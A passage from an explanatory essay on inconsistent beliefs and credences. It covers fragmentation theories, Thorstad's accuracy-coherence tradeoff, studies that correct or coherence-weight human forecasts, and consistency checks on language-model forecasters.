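which is impossible. Using the 0.8 and its complement, 0.2, gives the right answer, and so does using the 0.4 and its complement, 0.6. The forecaster can therefore plan the day without deciding which credence is wrong. This works because the answer is the same whichever number the forecaster picks. When the answers differ, isolating the contradiction only postpones the choice.

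### Beliefs in separate compartments

Some people keep conflicting beliefs apart without trying. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston 2022) discusses a man called Andy, who thinks when he is on foot that Charing Cross Road in London runs east to west, but thinks when he is on the train that it runs north to south. He has never noticed the conflict. Philosophers call this fragmentation. A fragmented agent keeps its beliefs in separate compartments and uses different ones for different tasks. Seth Yalcin compares such a mind to an atlas, in which each map has to be consistent but two maps can disagree.

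Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a theory of decision. They represent an agent with a table that gives a coherent set of credences for each situation the agent may face. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected value according to the credences for its current situation. For example, two people are trying to complete a word that has four blanks followed by "MT". Both would agree that "dreamt" ends in "mt" if someone asked, but only one of them thinks of the word while looking at the blanks. A single set of credences cannot represent the other person, who has the information when asked about "dreamt" but not when trying to fill in the blanks.

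The table also lets an agent respect every obvious logical step without knowing every logical truth, because different steps can appear in different rows, and thinking brings them together. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty offers John Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. Then he looks at its parts one at a time. The first is true only if it is sunny, the second rules out weather that is both sunny and windy, and the third is true only if it is windy. Each step adds a piece of information to every row of his table, until he sees that the sentence is a contradiction and declines the bet. On this theory, thinking is a choice with benefits and drawbacks, so an agent often has good reason to bring its compartments together, but no obligation to bring all of them together.

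Aaron Norby objects that fragmentation explains very little unless it can predict which compartment an agent will use. Otherwise it amounts to saying that only the beliefs people are using affect what they do. Elga and Rayo's table has to list the relevant situations, and if it divides them too finely, it becomes little more than a record of the agent's behavior.

### When two compartments bear on one decision

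Keeping each compartment coherent does not protect an agent that uses both for the same decision. Suppose the forecaster reads the weather service's report in the morning and has credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, then looks out of the window in the afternoon and has credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so that each pair is coherent. The forecaster is planning a garden party, and a tent would save $1,000 if it rains.

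- In the morning, a company offers the tent for $700. By the morning credences it is worth $800, so the forecaster hires it.
- In the afternoon, the company offers $650 to take it back. By the afternoon credences it is worth only $600, so the forecaster accepts.

The forecaster has lost $50 and has no tent. No single credence could have justified both decisions, because hiring the tent requires a credence in rain of at least 0.7 and returning it requires one of at most 0.65. Changing plans might have been sensible if the view from the window had provided new evidence, but the forecaster learned nothing new and only switched compartments.

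Johnston worries about the opposite danger, that an agent will use one compartment and ignore something important in the other. In an example based on the work of Berislav Marušić, someone resolves to quit smoking after failing several times. Their record is evidence that they will smoke again. But they have some control over what they do, and to plan on quitting they have to believe that they will succeed. If they believed only that, they would be ignoring their record. Johnston argues that it can be rational to believe both that they will fail and that they will succeed, and to use both beliefs in one decision, such as whether to make an expensive bet with a friend about not smoking for a month.

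Johnston defends keeping inconsistencies only when they come from different ways of reasoning, each of which is valuable and would lose something if the agent forced it to agree with the other. Someone who finds two different figures for the same payment in their tax records, by contrast, has to find the right one before going on, because the conflict comes from a simple mistake. Niko Kolodny argued that whenever two beliefs contradict each other, the agent must have formed at least one against the evidence. Johnston replies that this assumes the agent can weigh all the evidence on one scale, which may be impossible when some of it is a record of past behavior and some is a decision to behave differently.

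The smoker's case is weaker than it looks, because a single credence can take account of both kinds of evidence. Suppose a month without cigarettes is worth $2,000 to the smoker, who has a 0.3 chance of managing it without a bet and a 0.5 chance with one. If the smoker and the friend each stake $500, the smoker's expected winnings are zero, so the bet is worth 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. Both chances are low because of the smoker's record, and the bet raises the chance because the smoker has control over their own behavior. Johnston doubts that credences like these would be the right response to the evidence or would help the smoker decide, but admits that an agent using two contradictory beliefs cannot draw every conclusion that follows from them, and doubts that any general rule determines which ones it may draw.

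### Methods that give up some coherence

A bounded agent also has to choose how to form its beliefs. Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that the methods likely to give the most accurate judgments are often not those likely to give the most coherent ones.

His main example is about judging which of two cities is larger. An agent has a list of cues, such as whether a city has an airport, ordered by how reliably they pick out the larger city. A well-known rule called "take the best" goes down the list and stops at the first cue on which the cities differ. This is quick, but one strong cue can outweigh everything else. Thorstad considers a more cautious rule that keeps a running count and stops only when one city leads by two cues. Suppose three cities have these values, where a higher value suggests a larger city:

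| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cue 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cue 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cue 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The cautious rule stops after two cues when it compares A with C, because C leads on both. The other two comparisons take longer, and the early leader loses. Here are the cities that each rule picks, along with the results of counting all five cues:

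| Comparison | Take the best | Stop at a lead of two | Count all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | A |
| B and C | C | B | B |
| A and C | C | C | A |

The cautious rule ranks A above B and B above C, but it also ranks C above A, so its three verdicts cannot all be right. The take-the-best heuristic can never produce such a cycle.

The example proves that a reasonable-looking rule can be incoherent where a simpler one is coherent, but not that the incoherent rule is more accurate. A coherent rule does best whether the cities from largest to smallest are A, B and C or C, B and A. In the first order, the cautious rule gets two comparisons right, take-the-best gets none and counting all five gets three. In the second, the cautious rule gets one right and take-the-best gets all three.

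Thorstad argues for the gain in accuracy only in a footnote. As the required lead grows, the cautious rule comes closer to counting every cue, which in many settings is about as accurate as linear regression, a standard statistical method. But in this table, counting every cue is also coherent. Its disadvantage is that it makes 15 cue comparisons, while the cautious rule makes 11. The example therefore supports a tradeoff between coherence and effort better than one between coherence and accuracy. It is also unclear whether take the best needs improving. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), cite a study of 51 environments in which rules of this kind would make the same choice as a linear rule in at least 90 percent of comparisons. They add that simple rules are often more accurate when an agent has only a small sample to learn from.

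A different case supports Thorstad's claim better. Suppose an agent considers three orders of size, from largest to smallest, equally likely: ABC, BCA and CAB. A is larger than B in two of the three orders, B is larger than C in two, and C is larger than A in two. An agent that accepts all three verdicts will get exactly two right. If its verdicts had to be consistent with one another, it would get at most 1.67 right on average. So the inconsistent verdicts are more accurate, for the same reason that the author should believe every claim in the book.

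Thorstad also argues that using a variety of methods makes conflicts more likely. Suppose a shopper who buys cereal for Aunt Edna thinks carefully once, decides that Edna prefers muesli to granola, and relies on that judgment every week. The muesli boxes gradually get smaller and more expensive. Eventually the shopper thinks again and decides that Edna would now prefer granola, although nothing has changed since the previous week. A shopper who always chose by a quick rule based only on quality would never contradict themselves, but would keep buying the wrong cereal. The careful shopper is inconsistent because they don't have time to think carefully every week. But they have no reason to keep the inconsistency, which disappears when the new judgment replaces the old one.

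### Coherence as a test of rationality

Arkes and colleagues object to using coherence as a universal test of rationality. In their example, one person has a credence of 0.01 that HIV causes AIDS and 0.99 that it does not. Another has credences of 0.999 and 0.01, which are incoherent but much closer to the truth than the first person's coherent ones. The Brier scores, where lower means more accurate, are about 1.96 for the coherent credences and 0.0001 for the incoherent ones. A belief like the first person's kept the South African government from providing antiretroviral drugs in time, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

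Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. One common argument is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would keep paying to exchange each option for one they prefer, and so lose money on every cycle. The researchers found 107 articles on such cases, but none documented anyone being continually exploited in this way. They found another 1,036 articles on people who choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four had tested whether this inconsistency cost people money. In one of those experiments, the share of inconsistent choices fell from 33 percent to less than 5 percent after nine rounds in which the experimenters exploited the participants.

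Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless, since few researchers had looked. The four experiments also support correcting inconsistencies, because people lost money at first and became more consistent once they saw the losses. All of these studies concern choices and prices, so they provide little evidence about whether incoherent credences are less accurate. A survey of economists, which Arkes and colleagues also cite, addressed that question more directly and found no connection between coherence and accuracy.

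Arkes and colleagues also argue that checking for consistency takes too long. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which make almost 4.5 million pairs. Checking one pair per second would take about 156 eight-hour workdays, not the more than six years that they estimate. That is still far too long, and checking pairs would miss conflicts that appear only when three or more beliefs are considered together.

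Arkes and colleagues do think coherence is useful for some purposes. Certain male fish watch their rivals fight, and if A beats B and B beats C, they can infer that A would beat C, which helps them avoid attacking a rival that is too strong. Consistency also helps courts treat defendants equally. When researchers gave legal professionals DNA evidence as conditional probabilities, 45 percent found the defendant guilty, compared with 32 percent when the same evidence was given as counts of people. In both examples coherence serves some other goal, and Arkes and colleagues think an agent should value it only as far as it serves such goals.

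### Correcting the results of an incoherent method

Someone who thinks that agents should approximate coherence can accept much of this. The accuracy theorem compares sets of credences, not methods of forming them, so it does not imply that an agent should choose the method that produces the most coherent credences. Thorstad makes the same point to explain how his tradeoff is compatible with the theorem. An agent can be right to use a quick method that sometimes produces conflicts, and also right to correct the conflicts it notices.

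In the HIV example, the credences of 0.999 and 0.01 are far better than the coherent but mistaken ones, but they can still be improved. Moving them to the nearest coherent pair, 0.9945 and 0.0055, improves the Brier score from about 0.00010 to 0.00006. This gain is tiny because the credences were already so accurate, and it may not be worth the effort.

In the three-city example, the agent can use the conflict to decide what to recheck. The cautious rule compared A with C on only two cues, so the agent can check the other three. All three favor A, which reverses that result and leaves the consistent order A, B, C. The agent has now made 14 comparisons. It would have saved more comparisons if there had been no conflict, so the quick rule is a reasonable first step.

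When the three orders of size are equally likely, changing a verdict to make the set consistent lowers the average number of correct verdicts. The agent should correct its confidence instead. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in each of the three verdicts. At most two can be true, so the credences should add up to no more than 2, not 2.7. The nearest coherent credences are 0.67 each, and adopting them improves the Brier score by at least 0.16 whatever the true order is. The agent can still consider each verdict more likely than not.

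Both sides can agree on that correction, because it makes the agent more accurate. They disagree about whether coherence matters when it brings neither accuracy nor any other benefit. Daoust describes Kolodny's view that there is no reason to be consistent as such, because what matters is believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Others treat coherence as a requirement of rationality in its own right, and Thorstad asks them to explain how much accuracy an agent should give up for it. He is open to the idea that agents should apply their chosen methods as coherently as possible, but doubts that coherence should take complete priority over other goals even when applying those methods. For full beliefs the disagreement has practical consequences, since an author who insisted on consistency would have to abandon hundreds of well-supported claims or believe they had made no mistakes.

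## Studies of human judges

Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones always improves their total Brier score, but the improvement might be too small to matter to someone who forecasts stock prices or answers quiz questions. Researchers have studied three ways of using people's inconsistencies. An algorithm can correct one person's numbers, a group average can give more weight to the group's more coherent members, and people can revise their own conflicting answers. Success with one method is not evidence that the others work. For example, an algorithm might improve a forecaster's numbers by arithmetic alone, while the forecaster, looking at the same conflict, might change the wrong number.

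### Correcting forecasts by algorithm

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues corrected five sets of forecasts about real events. Business students had made predictions about stocks, other students about economic indicators, basketball fans about two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners about local real estate and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and for 24 events that each combined two simple ones with "and" or "or".

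The algorithm takes a few related events at a time, such as a combination and its two parts, and moves their probabilities to the nearest values that are coherent within that group, then moves on to the next group. A later correction can partly undo an earlier one, so the algorithm repeats the process. In these data it converged within ten rounds. No round can worsen a person's total Brier score, whichever events happen.

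| Forecasts | People | Average squared error, before and after | Gap between true and false events, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309, 0.273 | 0.064, 0.109 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243, 0.220 | 0.153, 0.172 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239, 0.205 | 0.140, 0.186 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228, 0.207 | 0.141, 0.169 |
| Real estate and pollution | 17 | 0.318, 0.257 | 0.129, 0.210 |

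The squared error fell by between 9 and 19 percent. The accuracy theorem guarantees that it cannot rise, so the only new information is the size of the gain. The last column is a better test because no theorem guarantees that a correction will increase it. It gives the average probability for events that happened minus the average for events that did not, and this gap widened in all five sets.

The corrected forecasts were still not very good. Those of the stock forecasters and the homeowners had average squared errors above 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering 0.5 to every question.

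The results for local correction are more encouraging. By working on small groups of a person's probabilities, the algorithm reduced the error in the stock forecasts to 0.273. Correcting all the probabilities together would have reduced it only slightly further, to 0.272. Unlike the harmful local corrections described earlier, this algorithm changes every belief in a group and returns to each group several times. The task was also easy, because no event combined more than two simple ones.

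In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked related questions so that they could check whether each person's answers were consistent. In the experiments with general-knowledge questions, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the statements about the moon landings were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

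Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.7 that Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 0.2 that Aldrin was, and 0.6 that it was one or the other. The first two should add up to the third but exceed it by 0.3. The nearest coherent values are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. Since Armstrong was first, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.29 to 0.26, even though the student's credence in the right answer drops. In the experiments, correction improved accuracy, and giving more weight to coherent students improved it further. Together, the two steps did up to 30 percent better than a simple average of the students' original answers.

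### Intelligence analysts and random numbers

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) measured the effect of correction separately. Fifty British intelligence analysts read about a detainee from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe and which of these the detainee had. They then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

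The four probabilities should have added up to 1. Half of the analysts had just trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies teach for weighing evidence, and their totals averaged 1.77. The other analysts' totals averaged 1.54. When the same analysts judged whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to almost exactly 1 on average.

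Mandel and colleagues compared the analysts' answers with the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives if the characteristics are independent within each tribe: 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. The average absolute error was 0.23. Moving each analyst's numbers to the nearest coherent set reduced the average error by 35 percent, to 0.15.

But the same correction reduced the error of randomly generated numbers from 0.33 to 0.21, a fall of about 36 percent. When four numbers should add up to 1, random numbers between 0 and 1 are too high on average, and the analysts' numbers were too. Correcting the total therefore helps even if the numbers aren't based on any knowledge about the detainee. The table below includes two simple strategies for comparison.

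| Answers | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts' original answers | 0.23 |
| Random numbers, corrected | 0.21 |
| Analysts' answers, corrected | 0.15 |
| 0.25 for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Analysts' answers, divided by their total | 0.13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.095 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' corrected answers | 0.09 |

An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe a probability of 0.25 would have been more accurate than the typical analyst was after correction. Averaging all 50 corrected sets brought the total reduction in error to 61 percent, but the result was only about as accurate as repeating the population figures. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, but it improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes and did not improve the random rankings.

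Dividing by the total worked slightly better than switching to the nearest coherent numbers by squared distance. Dividing gives less extreme numbers when the total is above 1, which probably helped here because even four equal numbers would have scored well. Mandel and colleagues warn that one cannot tell from the study which method is better in general, since it had only one set of right answers.

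The analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses had a larger average error than the others (0.26 compared with 0.21), but the difference was not statistically significant and almost disappeared after correction. Mandel and colleagues expect analysts to be more incoherent at work than in the experiment, where they answered the four questions one after another.

### Giving coherent judges more weight

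Someone who combines several people's forecasts can also treat incoherence as a sign of which people to trust less. A common method first corrects each person's numbers and then averages them with the weights

weight = *e*^(−*βd*),

where *d* is the distance from the person's original credences to the nearest coherent ones. The number *β* determines how heavily the method penalizes incoherence. If it is zero, everyone counts equally.

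For the forecaster who gives 0.8 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, *d* is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.141. Suppose a colleague gives 0.5 to each. Correction lowers the forecaster's credence in rain to 0.7 and leaves the colleague's at 0.5.

| *β* | Forecaster's weight | Colleague's weight | Combined credence in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.54 |
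| 100 | almost 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The method treats the colleague the same way whether they are coherent because they thought carefully or because they had no idea and answered 0.5 twice.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, corrected and combined nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. The combined forecasts were significantly more accurate when the correction weighted people by their likely credibility than when it used no weights. All the estimates concerned one election, so they are far from half a million independent tests.

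*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed six experiments from two earlier studies. Two were those with the 58 students and the general-knowledge questions. In the other four, 2,858 participants answered questions about an invented island with two species of turtle that look identical but differ in how often they carry certain genes. Participants learned some probabilities, such as how common each species was and how often it had a certain gene, and had to work out others, such as the probability that a turtle with the gene belonged to one of the species.

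Collins and colleagues corrected everyone's answers before comparing weighted with unweighted averages, so any remaining difference came from the weights. They drew random groups of up to 100 participants and repeated this 1,000 times for each experiment. Weighting reduced the average absolute error by as much as 21.4 percent on the general-knowledge questions and 38.0 percent on the turtle questions. Most of the benefit came with the first ten or so group members.

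They suggest that coherence can help in two ways. The first is causal. The reasoning that makes answers coherent also makes them correct, so someone who applies Bayes' theorem properly to the turtles will get answers that are both. The second is diagnostic. Coherence is a sign of knowledge, so someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one or the other", which is coherent even if they have never thought about the rules of probability.

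The general-knowledge experiments provide evidence for the diagnostic route. Thirty of the students saw related statements separated by all the other topics, while the other 28 saw them one after another. Weighting worked better when the statements were separated. With groups of only two, it beat the simple average in more than 82 percent of the simulations, compared with more than 59 percent when the statements came together. Students who see related statements together can make their numbers add up without knowing the answer. This is much harder when the statements are 60 questions apart, because they have to remember their earlier numbers, which students who know the answer don't need to do.

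So it makes sense to put related questions together and make the links between them obvious if coherent reasoning leads to the right answer, but it is better to keep them apart if coherence is only a sign of who knows the answer.

Some of the 21.4 percent gain may reflect how Collins and colleagues scored accuracy. They used absolute error, which rewards exaggeration when the right answer is either 0 or 1, and they note that heavy weights often favored people who were both coherent and certain. The turtle result doesn't have this problem, because the right answers there were probabilities. The simulated groups also reused the same 58 students, sometimes including one student several times. Running more simulations therefore makes the averages more precise for those students but doesn't show how well the method would work with others.

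In the study of intelligence analysts, weighting was slightly less accurate than a simple average of the corrected answers. Mandel and colleagues suggest that coherence could not reveal who knew more because the analysts had all the relevant information in front of them, but the participants in the turtle experiments also had all the information they needed. A more likely explanation is that anyone can make four probabilities add up to 1 without considering the evidence, whereas passing the turtle check usually required the same reasoning as finding the right answer.

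### When heavy weights reduce accuracy

In one version of the turtle task, the most severe weighting did worse in groups of 100 than in groups of 25. Collins and colleagues traced this to four participants who had answered 0.5 to every question. Their answers were perfectly coherent but had an average error of about 0.25. With *β* at 100, almost all the weight goes to the most coherent people in the group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who answers this way. If one person in 350 does, a group of 25 has about a 7 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 100 has about a 25 percent chance. Even so, weighting was still more accurate on average than simple averaging.

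A better check can catch some of these people. A student who gives 0.5 to Armstrong and 0.5 to "not Armstrong" passes the check that the two add up to 1. But if the student also gives 0.5 to Aldrin and 0.5 to "Armstrong or Aldrin", the separate probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to 1, when they should add up to the 0.5 given to "Armstrong or Aldrin". In the 2013 study by Karvetski and colleagues, weighting was more accurate without the first check.

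A coherence check cannot catch a student who is certain that Aldrin was first and answers every question accordingly, because that student is as coherent as one who is certain about Armstrong. Heavy weights can then make the group adopt the mistake. On the general-knowledge questions, increasing *β* lowered the average error but also slightly lowered the share of simulated groups that did better than a simple average. Collins and colleagues therefore prefer a method that allows moderate weights, and recommend designing the questions so that people cannot easily be coherent by accident.

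### Coherence on one question and accuracy on another

To combine a group's answers to one question, Collins and colleagues also weighted people by their coherence on other questions. On the general-knowledge questions, this brought small and uneven gains when related statements appeared far apart, and almost none when they appeared together. A student who knows about the moon landings may know little about other topics. The weighting worked better on the turtle questions, which all required similar reasoning.

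This helps to explain the most direct evidence against a link between coherence and accuracy, the survey of economists that Arkes and colleagues cited. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) reports interviews with 133 people, 123 of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. The interviewer asked men who looked at least 40 about prostate cancer and the PSA test, a blood test that screens for it.

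The consistency check used Bayes' theorem, which requires that

P(cancer given a positive test) / P(positive test given cancer) = P(cancer) / P(positive test).

Respondents estimated the two probabilities on the left, and the researchers supplied the two on the right. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing respondents' estimates of other risks with published figures. On average, respondents put the lifetime risk of getting prostate cancer at 0.27 and of dying from it at 0.06, while the published figures were about 0.18 and 0.03. Respondents who passed the consistency check were no more accurate about these risks than the others, and if anything slightly less so.

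The check depends only on a ratio, so someone can pass it with bad estimates. The published figures for the two probabilities on the left are 0.34 and 0.68. Answers of 0.45 and 0.90 have the same ratio, but both are too high. Someone can also pass without knowing how many men get or die from prostate cancer. The survey is therefore good evidence that consistency about a medical test is a poor guide to someone's knowledge of the disease. It is not evidence against correcting inconsistent beliefs, because it did not compare anyone's beliefs before and after a correction. Correcting the ratio would also have left the estimates of lifetime risk unchanged.

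Berg and colleagues calculate that a survey of this size had a 96.7 percent chance of detecting a correlation of one third between inconsistency and inaccuracy. For a correlation of 0.15, the chance was only about 40 percent. They also found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs affected whether men took the PSA test. Those decisions depended more on advice from doctors and relatives than on beliefs about cancer risks.

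George Wright and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in several studies between 1987 and 1994, which found no consistent link between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that these studies had too few participants to detect a link reliably. They also object that Wright and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging squared errors, which cannot cancel out, but measured coherence by averaging unsquared errors, which can. Someone whose probabilities added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another would therefore look perfectly coherent.

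Later studies did find links between coherence and accuracy. Superforecasters, the most accurate 2 percent of participants in a large tournament on world politics, were more coherent than other forecasters. The poker study described earlier found mostly positive links, perhaps because all its questions drew on the same experience of cards. But these correlations do not show that becoming more coherent would make anyone more accurate, since people who know more or think harder may do better on both measures.

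### Averaging one's own estimates

A person working alone can still combine several estimates by answering the same question more than once. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again. They found that people give different answers the second time, and that averaging a person's answers can improve accuracy.

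The forecaster's nearest coherent correction is an average of this kind. The morning's credence in rain was 0.8, and the afternoon's credence of 0.4 in no rain implies 0.6 for rain. Their average is 0.7. For any two estimates of the same quantity,

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (half the difference between them)².

Half the difference between the forecaster's two estimates is 0.1, so averaging them lowers the expected squared error by 0.01 compared with picking one at random, whether or not it rains. The average can still be worse than the better of the two estimates. If it rains, for example, 0.8 is closer to the truth than the average of 0.7.

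Averaging two answers from the same person helps less when both contain the same mistake. If the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes a tenth of the expected squared error, compared with half when the errors are independent. A second answer is therefore more useful if the person reaches it in a different way. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig's method, dialectical bootstrapping, encourages this by having people consider how their first answer might be wrong before they answer again.

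In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo question whether answers about airports are beliefs at all, since people know so little about the subject that they may be guessing. If so, the benefit of averaging such answers may not extend to conflicts between more firmly held beliefs.

### Showing people their own conflicting answers

To find conflicts between beliefs that people really hold, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 500 American adults sets of three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, then whether they are mammals, then whether every mammal has hair.

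Some participants saw the questions in this order, and others saw them in reverse. In the first order, many people answer the question about whales' hair before thinking about mammals. To discourage guessing, the researchers let participants answer "I don't know" and counted any set that included this answer as consistent.

In this order, 20.5 percent of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 percent in the reverse order. The researchers assigned the orders at random, so the difference came from the order, not from what participants knew. Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people notice and correct inconsistencies mainly among beliefs that come to mind at the same time, as one would expect of an agent that cannot check all its beliefs.

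They doubt that the results require the separate mental compartments that fragmentation theories describe, because the three questions concern the same topic. A defender of those theories could reply that the compartments are smaller than topics, but very small compartments would explain little.

All participants then saw their three answers together and could choose which ones to change. Those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want a change. Of the 83 people who revised an answer, about 70 percent chose one that was responsible for an inconsistency. This suggests that people care about consistency, even on a subject as unimportant to them as whale hair, and that many of their inconsistencies persist only because nobody has pointed them out.

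A second experiment, with 274 participants, tested whether inconsistent answers reflected inconsistent beliefs. It added pairs in which the second question changes the apparent meaning of the first, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?" followed by "Do male ducks lay eggs?". Someone who answers yes and then no has probably taken the first question to be about kinds of duck, and may have had consistent beliefs. Of the participants who gave inconsistent answers to questions like these, only 8 percent blamed their answers, while 87 percent blamed their reading of the question. For questions like those about whales, 42 percent blamed their answers and 56 percent blamed their reading. Many apparent conflicts may therefore be misunderstandings, for which changing the belief would be the wrong response. By the strictest count, only 8 percent of all participants gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise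 them and blamed the answers themselves.

The researchers did not ask people how they would change their answers, so the experiments cannot show whether revision made their beliefs more accurate. Someone who thinks that whales have no hair, that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair could become consistent by changing any one of these beliefs.

Question order provides some indirect evidence about accuracy. In the first experiment, 27 percent of participants gave answers that were both consistent and correct when the question about whales' hair, or its equivalent, came first, and 39 percent did when it came last. This 12-percentage-point increase is almost as large as the fall in inconsistent answers, so bringing the relevant facts to mind beforehand seems to have made people more accurate as well as more consistent.

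That may be harder to achieve with probabilities. Many participants knew the facts about mammals that they needed to answer correctly, and the order of the questions helped them remember. A forecaster who sees 0.8 and 0.4 side by side may notice the conflict just as easily but remember no fact that shows which number to change.

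## Experiments with language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have limited computation, and researchers can examine their answers in bulk. A researcher can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate sessions, so that no answer influences another. The model might give a probability of 0.8 for rain in one session and 0.4 for no rain in the next, though the two should add up to 1. The researcher can then correct such conflicts automatically and compare the original and corrected probabilities with what happened. These experiments measure a model's answers, whether or not those answers reflect beliefs.

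### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All concerned events after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o then rephrased and combined the questions into sets whose answers should obey ten rules. The table illustrates the rules with weather examples. Its last two columns give the correlation, across models, between how badly a model broke each rule and its forecasting error.

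| Check | What it requires | Site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Rain and no rain add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Heavy rain is no more probable than rain | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "Rain and wind" is no more probable than either, and at least their sum minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "Rain or wind" is at least as probable as either, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
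| And-or | Rain plus wind equals "rain and wind" plus "rain or wind" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "Rain or wind" equals rain plus "wind without rain" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Rain times wind given rain equals "rain and wind" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule with a third event, such as cold | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | Rain equals the weighted average of rain given wind and rain given no wind | 0.20 | −0.11 |
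| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues measured the largest profit that a trader could guarantee from each. They imagined a market that opens at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves the probability of a statement from *p* to *q* earns ln(*q*/*p*) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. With credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, the best trade moves them to 0.71 and 0.29 and earns about 5 cents whether or not it rains. Those are the nearest coherent credences under the logarithmic score, and the profit is the degree of incoherence under that score. A set of answers failed a check if the guaranteed profit was at least 1 cent, which is about what answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation allow. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check more than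 half the time.

The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of twenty, and it comes from fewer than 15 combinations of model and prompt. Better models may simply be better at both tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. These correlations are not far below those for all ten checks together.

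The conditional checks may be more informative because they are harder to pass by hedging. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the same arithmetic, this forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, failing only "but" and the two conditional checks. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with error.

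### Correcting the answers against each other

If inconsistent models forecast badly, making them consistent might improve their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to find out. It answers a question in three steps:

1. It generates related questions, such as the negation.
2. It asks the model each question separately.
3. It finds the coherent answers that the trader would move to, and returns the one for the original question.

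The system can also run on its own corrected answers for further rounds, each of which multiplies the number of queries. With all ten checks, the cost would have risen from about 2 cents per question for one round to about $2,500 for four, so the researchers tested repeated rounds with only three of the checks, on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. The error is the average squared error per question.

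| Checks used for correction | Average violation of those checks, before and after | Average violation of all ten, after | Forecasting error, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036, 0.003 and 0.013, 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

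Every version became more consistent on the checks it used. Accuracy improved in two versions and got worse in the two that used negation, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that it did not reliably improve. The gains in consistency also did not reliably spread to other checks. Correcting answers against their negations more than doubled the average violation of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and raised the failure rate on the "and" check from 20 to 65 percent. This resembles the local corrections described earlier, which resolve one conflict and create others.

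### Why greater consistency did not bring accuracy

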